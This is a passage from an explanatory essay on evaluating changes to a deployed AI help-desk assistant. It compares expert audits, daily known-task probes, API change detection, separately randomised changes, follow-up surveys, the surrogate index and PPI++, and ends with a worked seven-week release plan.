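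The saving is smaller if the engineers read conversations chosen purely at random and the company uses the grader's verdicts only to refine the estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for this case: the number of human judgements needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the human verdicts that the grader's verdicts explain. R² is about 27% for this grader, so an A/B test that needed 78,000 human judgements per group would still need about 57,000.

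Continuing the audits after launch also shows how people's use of the product changes. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose two-week trial covers only routine debugging, but programmers later use it to move code to a new system.

Experts disagree, as METR's maintainers did, so two of them should judge some of the same conversations. Experts also can't tell from a chat log whether a connection lasted 30 days.

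### Known tasks sent through the live service

The error rate in an audit can rise because customers ask harder questions. To check whether the service has changed, a company can send it the same tasks every day and compare the answers with known correct ones. These tasks have to reach the service by the same route as customers' requests, or the test will miss faults like those in Claude Code.

Suppose the company sends 500 tasks a day, and 2% normally fail, but 22% fail on a misconfigured server. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, as at the start of Anthropic's 2025 incident, the fault adds about one failure a day to the usual ten, and nobody would notice. If the share rises to 16%, the fault adds 16 failures, which the company would notice the same day. So the daily test would have caught the bug when it spread, but probably not in the weeks before.

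Outsiders can do some of this monitoring too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 live services over more than four months. The researchers recorded the probabilities each service returned for a single token and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details.

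Some services don't report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead uses prompts for which two different next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model affects how often each appears. This costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. Both techniques show only that a model has changed, so a company would still have to run graded tasks to learn whether the model got worse.

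### Separately randomised changes

If a company makes three changes in the same week, daily tests can show when a decline began but not which change caused it. Its engineers can separate the effects by switching each change on or off at random for each customer, independently of the others, which produces eight combinations. To estimate the effect of one change, they compare the half of customers who have it with the half who don't. Every customer contributes to all three estimates, so testing three changes takes no more customers than testing one.

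Some changes do harm only in combination. A new model might give good instructions until a second change shortens its answers and removes a vital step. To detect such an interaction, the company needs four times as many customers as it would need to detect an effect of the same size from a single change.

Engineers also have to keep every combination working, and they can't randomise everything. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward altered the whole GPT-4o model, so the company would have had to train another model without it for comparison. Engineers can't randomise a bug they don't know about either. Chou and colleagues recommend recording what each experiment changed, for whom and on which version of the model, including abandoned experiments. Engineers could at least use these records to identify possible causes.

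### Questions after the consequences

When a company's own records don't contain the outcome, it has to ask its customers. People in the television-shopping experiment changed their ratings once they learned what they had bought, so the help desk could wait 30 days before messaging customers. It should ask whether the connection has dropped since, rather than whether the assistant was helpful, because people can report an event more reliably than they can judge what caused it.

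The company should survey a random sample of everyone who used the assistant, not just those who clicked "solved". Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, warns against outcomes that exist only for some customers, such as satisfaction among people who bought something. If the new version leads more people with difficult faults to click "solved", comparing those who clicked under each version would mean comparing different kinds of customer.

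Many people won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose the company messages 1,000 customers, 240 reply, and 66% of them say the problem is still solved. It then telephones a random 100 of the other 760, keeps trying until it reaches nearly all of them, and 84% of those it reaches say the same. The estimate for everyone is 0.24 × 66% + 0.76 × 84%, or about 80%. The message replies alone gave an estimate 14 points too low, and messaging another 10,000 customers would not have corrected it.

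### The surrogate index

If the company doesn't want to wait 30 days for every decision, it can try to predict the outcome with a surrogate index:

1. Using customers whose 30-day outcome it knows, the company fits a model that predicts this outcome from early signals, such as the click and whether the connection dropped in the first week.
2. It applies the model to every customer in the A/B test.
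3. It subtracts the average prediction for the old version from the average for the new one.

The earlier help-desk forecast came from a simple index with one signal. It predicted a 4.2-point gain in lasting solutions, but they fell by 3 points. Additional signals help if they capture the effects that the first one misses. In Chen's simulated advertising data, the index underestimated the effect by about 65% when it used only website visits. Adding a signal that carried half of the missing influence reduced the error to 32%, and adding one that carried all of it removed almost all of the error. But a company usually can't know how much its signals miss.

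The index has worked well in some cases. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on more than a month of data were indistinguishable from those based on customers' actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to compare decisions based on the two kinds of estimate. They also describe a failure at Pandora, where methods that relied on ordinary listening records often misjudged the long-term effect of adverts and sometimes got even its direction wrong.

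A company with many completed experiments can instead use them to predict the later effects of a new one. Hartog and colleagues find past DoorDash experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new experiment, then base their prediction on the later effects in those experiments. They therefore don't need to assume that a customer's early behaviour captures the whole effect. But Sigerson and colleagues report that many companies have too few long experiments to use this method.

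### Correcting the prediction with PPI++

By the time of a decision, the company often knows the outcome for the customers who joined the test first. Prediction-powered inference uses these known cases to correct the prediction. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed a version that also adjusts how much weight the predictions get:

estimate = effect in known cases + λ × (predicted effect in all cases − predicted effect in known cases)

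Suppose the new help-desk version lowers lasting solutions by 2.5 points in the cases whose outcomes are known. The model predicts a gain of 5 points for those cases and 4 points for all cases, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then −2.5 + 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −3 points, whereas the surrogate index would give +4 points.

The prediction for the known cases was wrong by 7.5 points, but this error doesn't carry over into the estimate because PPI++ uses only the difference between the two predictions. Here, this difference suggests the known cases happen to make the new version look slightly too good, so PPI++ lowers the estimate by half a point.

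The company calculates λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the two groups are similar, then:

λ = covariance of outcome and prediction / variance of prediction

If the predictions are useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is the effect in the known cases. The original method always set λ to 1, so poor predictions could make the estimate less precise than it would be without them.

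Even PPI++ can lose a little precision when there are few known cases, because the company has to estimate λ from them. For data that follow a bell curve, predictions help only if their correlation with the outcome is above 0.2 with 27 known cases, or above 0.1 with 102, according to a result cited in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026). The paper also warns that testing the model on the cases it learned from makes the predictions look too accurate. The company can avoid this by dividing the cases into five parts and predicting each part with a model fitted to the other four.

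### Chen's comparison

Chen compared seven ways of estimating a late effect in eleven simulated settings and two large public datasets from marketing experiments. The methods included the surrogate index, PPI++ and estimating from the known cases alone.

When its assumptions held, the index was more precise than PPI++. With outcomes known for a fifth of customers, using those customers alone gave a typical error 2.9 times as large as the index's and 1.4 times as large as that of PPI++. In a simulated six-week test, the index was as precise as the full results after two and a half weeks, and PPI++ after about five and a half.

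Chen then let part of the effect bypass the proxy. A sound method's 95% intervals should contain the true effect about 95% of the time. Chen also tried a warning test that checks whether the index and PPI++ differ by more than chance would explain. The table gives results for 10,000 customers.

| Share of effect that bypasses the proxy | Index intervals containing the true effect | PPI++ intervals containing it | Warning given |
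|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 96% | 13% |
| 40% | 2% | 96% | 63% |

When 20% of the effect bypasses the proxy, the index is unreliable, but the test seldom detects this. Adding customers doesn't solve the problem, because the index's intervals narrow around the wrong value. With 100,000 customers, the test usually detects a 20% bypass, but a 3% bypass is enough to make the intervals unreliable.

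The first dataset, published by Kevin Hillstrom, covers 64,000 customers of a retailer, two thirds of whom received a marketing email. The proxy was a visit to the website and the outcome was a purchase. The email increased visits, but visitors who had received it were also more likely to buy (6.4% did, compared with 5.4% of other visitors), so visits didn't capture its whole effect on purchases. Chen repeatedly hid the purchases of a random 80% of customers and checked how closely each method reproduced the result from the full data.

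The index was biased by 24.9%, its 95% intervals contained the full-data result only 7.2% of the time, and the warning test was triggered in 11% of the random splits. PPI++ was almost unbiased, and its intervals contained the result 97% of the time, but it was only 3% more precise than using the known cases alone. The index underestimated a real gain, so its error might not have mattered for the decision, but a retailer that used it to decide how much to spend on emails would have spent too little.

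In the second dataset, from the advertising company Criteo, the index underestimated the effect by 49%. With all 14 million people, the test gave a warning every time. With samples of 100,000 people, the index's intervals contained the full-data result 18% of the time, and the test gave a warning in 20% of the samples.

The best argument for the index comes from Chen's simulation of 200 small experiments, half of which had no effect. Deciding by the index instead of the known cases reduced the value lost through wrong decisions by 52%, because the company found many more real improvements. PPI++ reduced it by only 12%. When Chen made the proxy point in the wrong direction in a tenth of the experiments, a company using the index launched about three harmful versions for every 200 experiments, up from 0.2, while one using PPI++ still launched fewer than one. Even so, the company using the index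 lost less value overall. The index may therefore suit a company that makes many small, reversible changes, but PPI++ is safer for deciding whether to launch a new model that could seriously harm customers.

### Rare outcomes, drift and non-random follow-up

PPI++ depends on its known cases, which can contain almost no information when outcomes are rare. In samples of 30,000 from the Criteo data, its 95% intervals contained the full-data result only 85% of the time. On average, the known cases in the group that saw no adverts included fewer than two buyers. A company should therefore count the known events in each group rather than the people.

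Drift is a problem because the known cases are usually the customers who joined first. PPI++ can correct for much of a change in the mix of customers during the test. In one simulation with a strong shift, the known cases alone underestimated the effect by 47% and PPI++ by 5%. But when the effect itself grew over time and the early signals didn't reflect that growth, PPI++ underestimated it by 34%, about as much as the known cases alone. If the help desk tests a new version as a storm approaches, the first week's outcomes can't show how well it handles storm damage.

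The company also has to know why some outcomes are missing. Song, Kluger and colleagues show that if the chance of learning an outcome depends on the outcome itself, every method they tested is biased, including one that uses only the known cases. This would happen, for example, if the company learned outcomes from follow-up messages and mostly unhappy customers replied.

A new version can also affect which outcomes arrive first, as in the example of the damaged cables. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) examines this problem for companies that analyse results as they arrive. The help desk learns of a failure as soon as the customer comes back, but can confirm a success only after 30 days. Ten days into the test, every known outcome would be a failure. The company should count a case only after its 30 days are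 over, even if the customer came back on day two.

Chen's results also apply only to a single review on a date chosen in advance. If the company checks every morning and stops at the first significant difference, it will get many more false alarms unless it uses statistical methods designed for continuous monitoring.

### Which design detects which failure

| Design | Gain that fades or reverses | Errors users don't notice | Later fault in the live service | Cause of a decline |
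|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long holdout | Yes | If they affect the outcome | Not if it harms both versions | No |
| Random expert audits | No | Yes | If audits continue | Sometimes |
| Known tasks, sent daily | No | On the chosen tasks | Yes, unless few requests are affected | Narrows down the date |
| Separately randomised changes | If the test lasts long enough | Only with audits | No | Yes, for planned changes |
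| Follow-up questions | Yes | Once the harm is visible | Slowly | No |
| Surrogate index | Only if early signals reflect it | No | No | No |
| PPI++ | Once enough outcomes are known | If they affect the outcome | No | No |

None of these designs reliably detects a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. To detect such harms, the company needs to search all its traffic automatically and give people a way to report serious incidents.

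### A release plan for the help desk

Suppose 1,000 customers a day contact the help desk with a new problem, and the company wants to introduce a new model and an instruction to give shorter answers. It has already replayed recent conversations with both changes.

The company first defines the outcome for every customer. A problem counts as solved if, for 30 days, the customer doesn't contact the company about it again by chat, telephone or email and the router records no repeated loss of connection. The old version solves the problem for 79.4% of customers. The company wants to be able to detect a drop of 2 percentage points, which requires about 6,500 customers in each group. In two full weeks, it gets 7,000 customers with each change and 7,000 without it.

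| Day | What the company does | Rule agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Gives both changes to 5% of new customers (350 people); engineers read every conversation | Stop if an engineer confirms any dangerous advice, or if more than 15% of customers ask for a human (normally 10%) |
| 8–21 | Randomises the two changes separately, giving four groups of 3,500; engineers audit 500 random conversations per group | Stop if an engineer confirms any dangerous advice; don't launch because of a rise in clicks |
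| 22–51 | Gives new customers the old version; telephones 300 random customers per group after their 30 days | Investigate if customers' answers contradict the records |
| 45 | Knows the outcome for half of the 14,000 customers; estimates each effect with PPI++ | Drop a change if its estimated effect is a loss of more than 2.1 points |
| 52 | Knows the outcome for all 14,000 | Launch a change if its 95% interval rules out a loss of more than 2 points |
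| From 53 | Keeps 5% of new customers on the old version for six months | Reverse the launch if a scheduled review finds a significant loss |

The first week can reveal only serious problems. If the engineers find no dangerous advice in 350 conversations, the true rate could still be almost 0.9%.

On day 45, the company has the 30-day outcome for everyone who joined in the first of the two weeks, and at least 24 days of early signals for the rest. If those signals account for 60% of the variation in the outcome, the PPI++ estimate has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the known cases alone. The threshold of 2.1 points corresponds to a 1% significance level. A change that truly made the outcome 3 points worse would fail this check about 87% of the time. Because the company uses this review only to drop a change, the extra look can't increase the risk of launching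 a bad version.

By day 52, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so a change passes if its estimated loss is below about 0.7 points. A change that makes no difference would pass about 83% of the time, and one that causes a 2-point loss would pass 2.5% of the time. If both changes pass, the company also compares the 3,500 customers who had both with the 3,500 who had neither. If that comparison shows a significant loss, the company launches only one of the changes.

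The company reviews the holdout two, four and six months after the launch. Because it looks three times, it requires a significance level of 1.7% each time instead of 5%. At the first review, it knows the outcome for about 1,500 holdout customers, enough to detect a loss of a little over 3 points. By the last review, it can detect a loss less than half that size.

It also sends 200 known problems through the chat window every day, to both the old and the new version. If the new version's weekly average falls 3 points below the previous month's, say, from 90% solved to 87%, engineers investigate. If they can't fix the cause within two days, they restore the last configuration that worked. If both versions decline, they first check the servers and software that the two versions share.

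Chou and colleagues point out that not every decision needs every kind of evidence, and seven weeks of testing would be excessive for a new button colour. A company in a hurry could launch on day 22 and keep a larger holdout. It would benefit from a good version a month sooner, but a bad one could serve most of its customers for weeks before the 30-day results revealed the problem.
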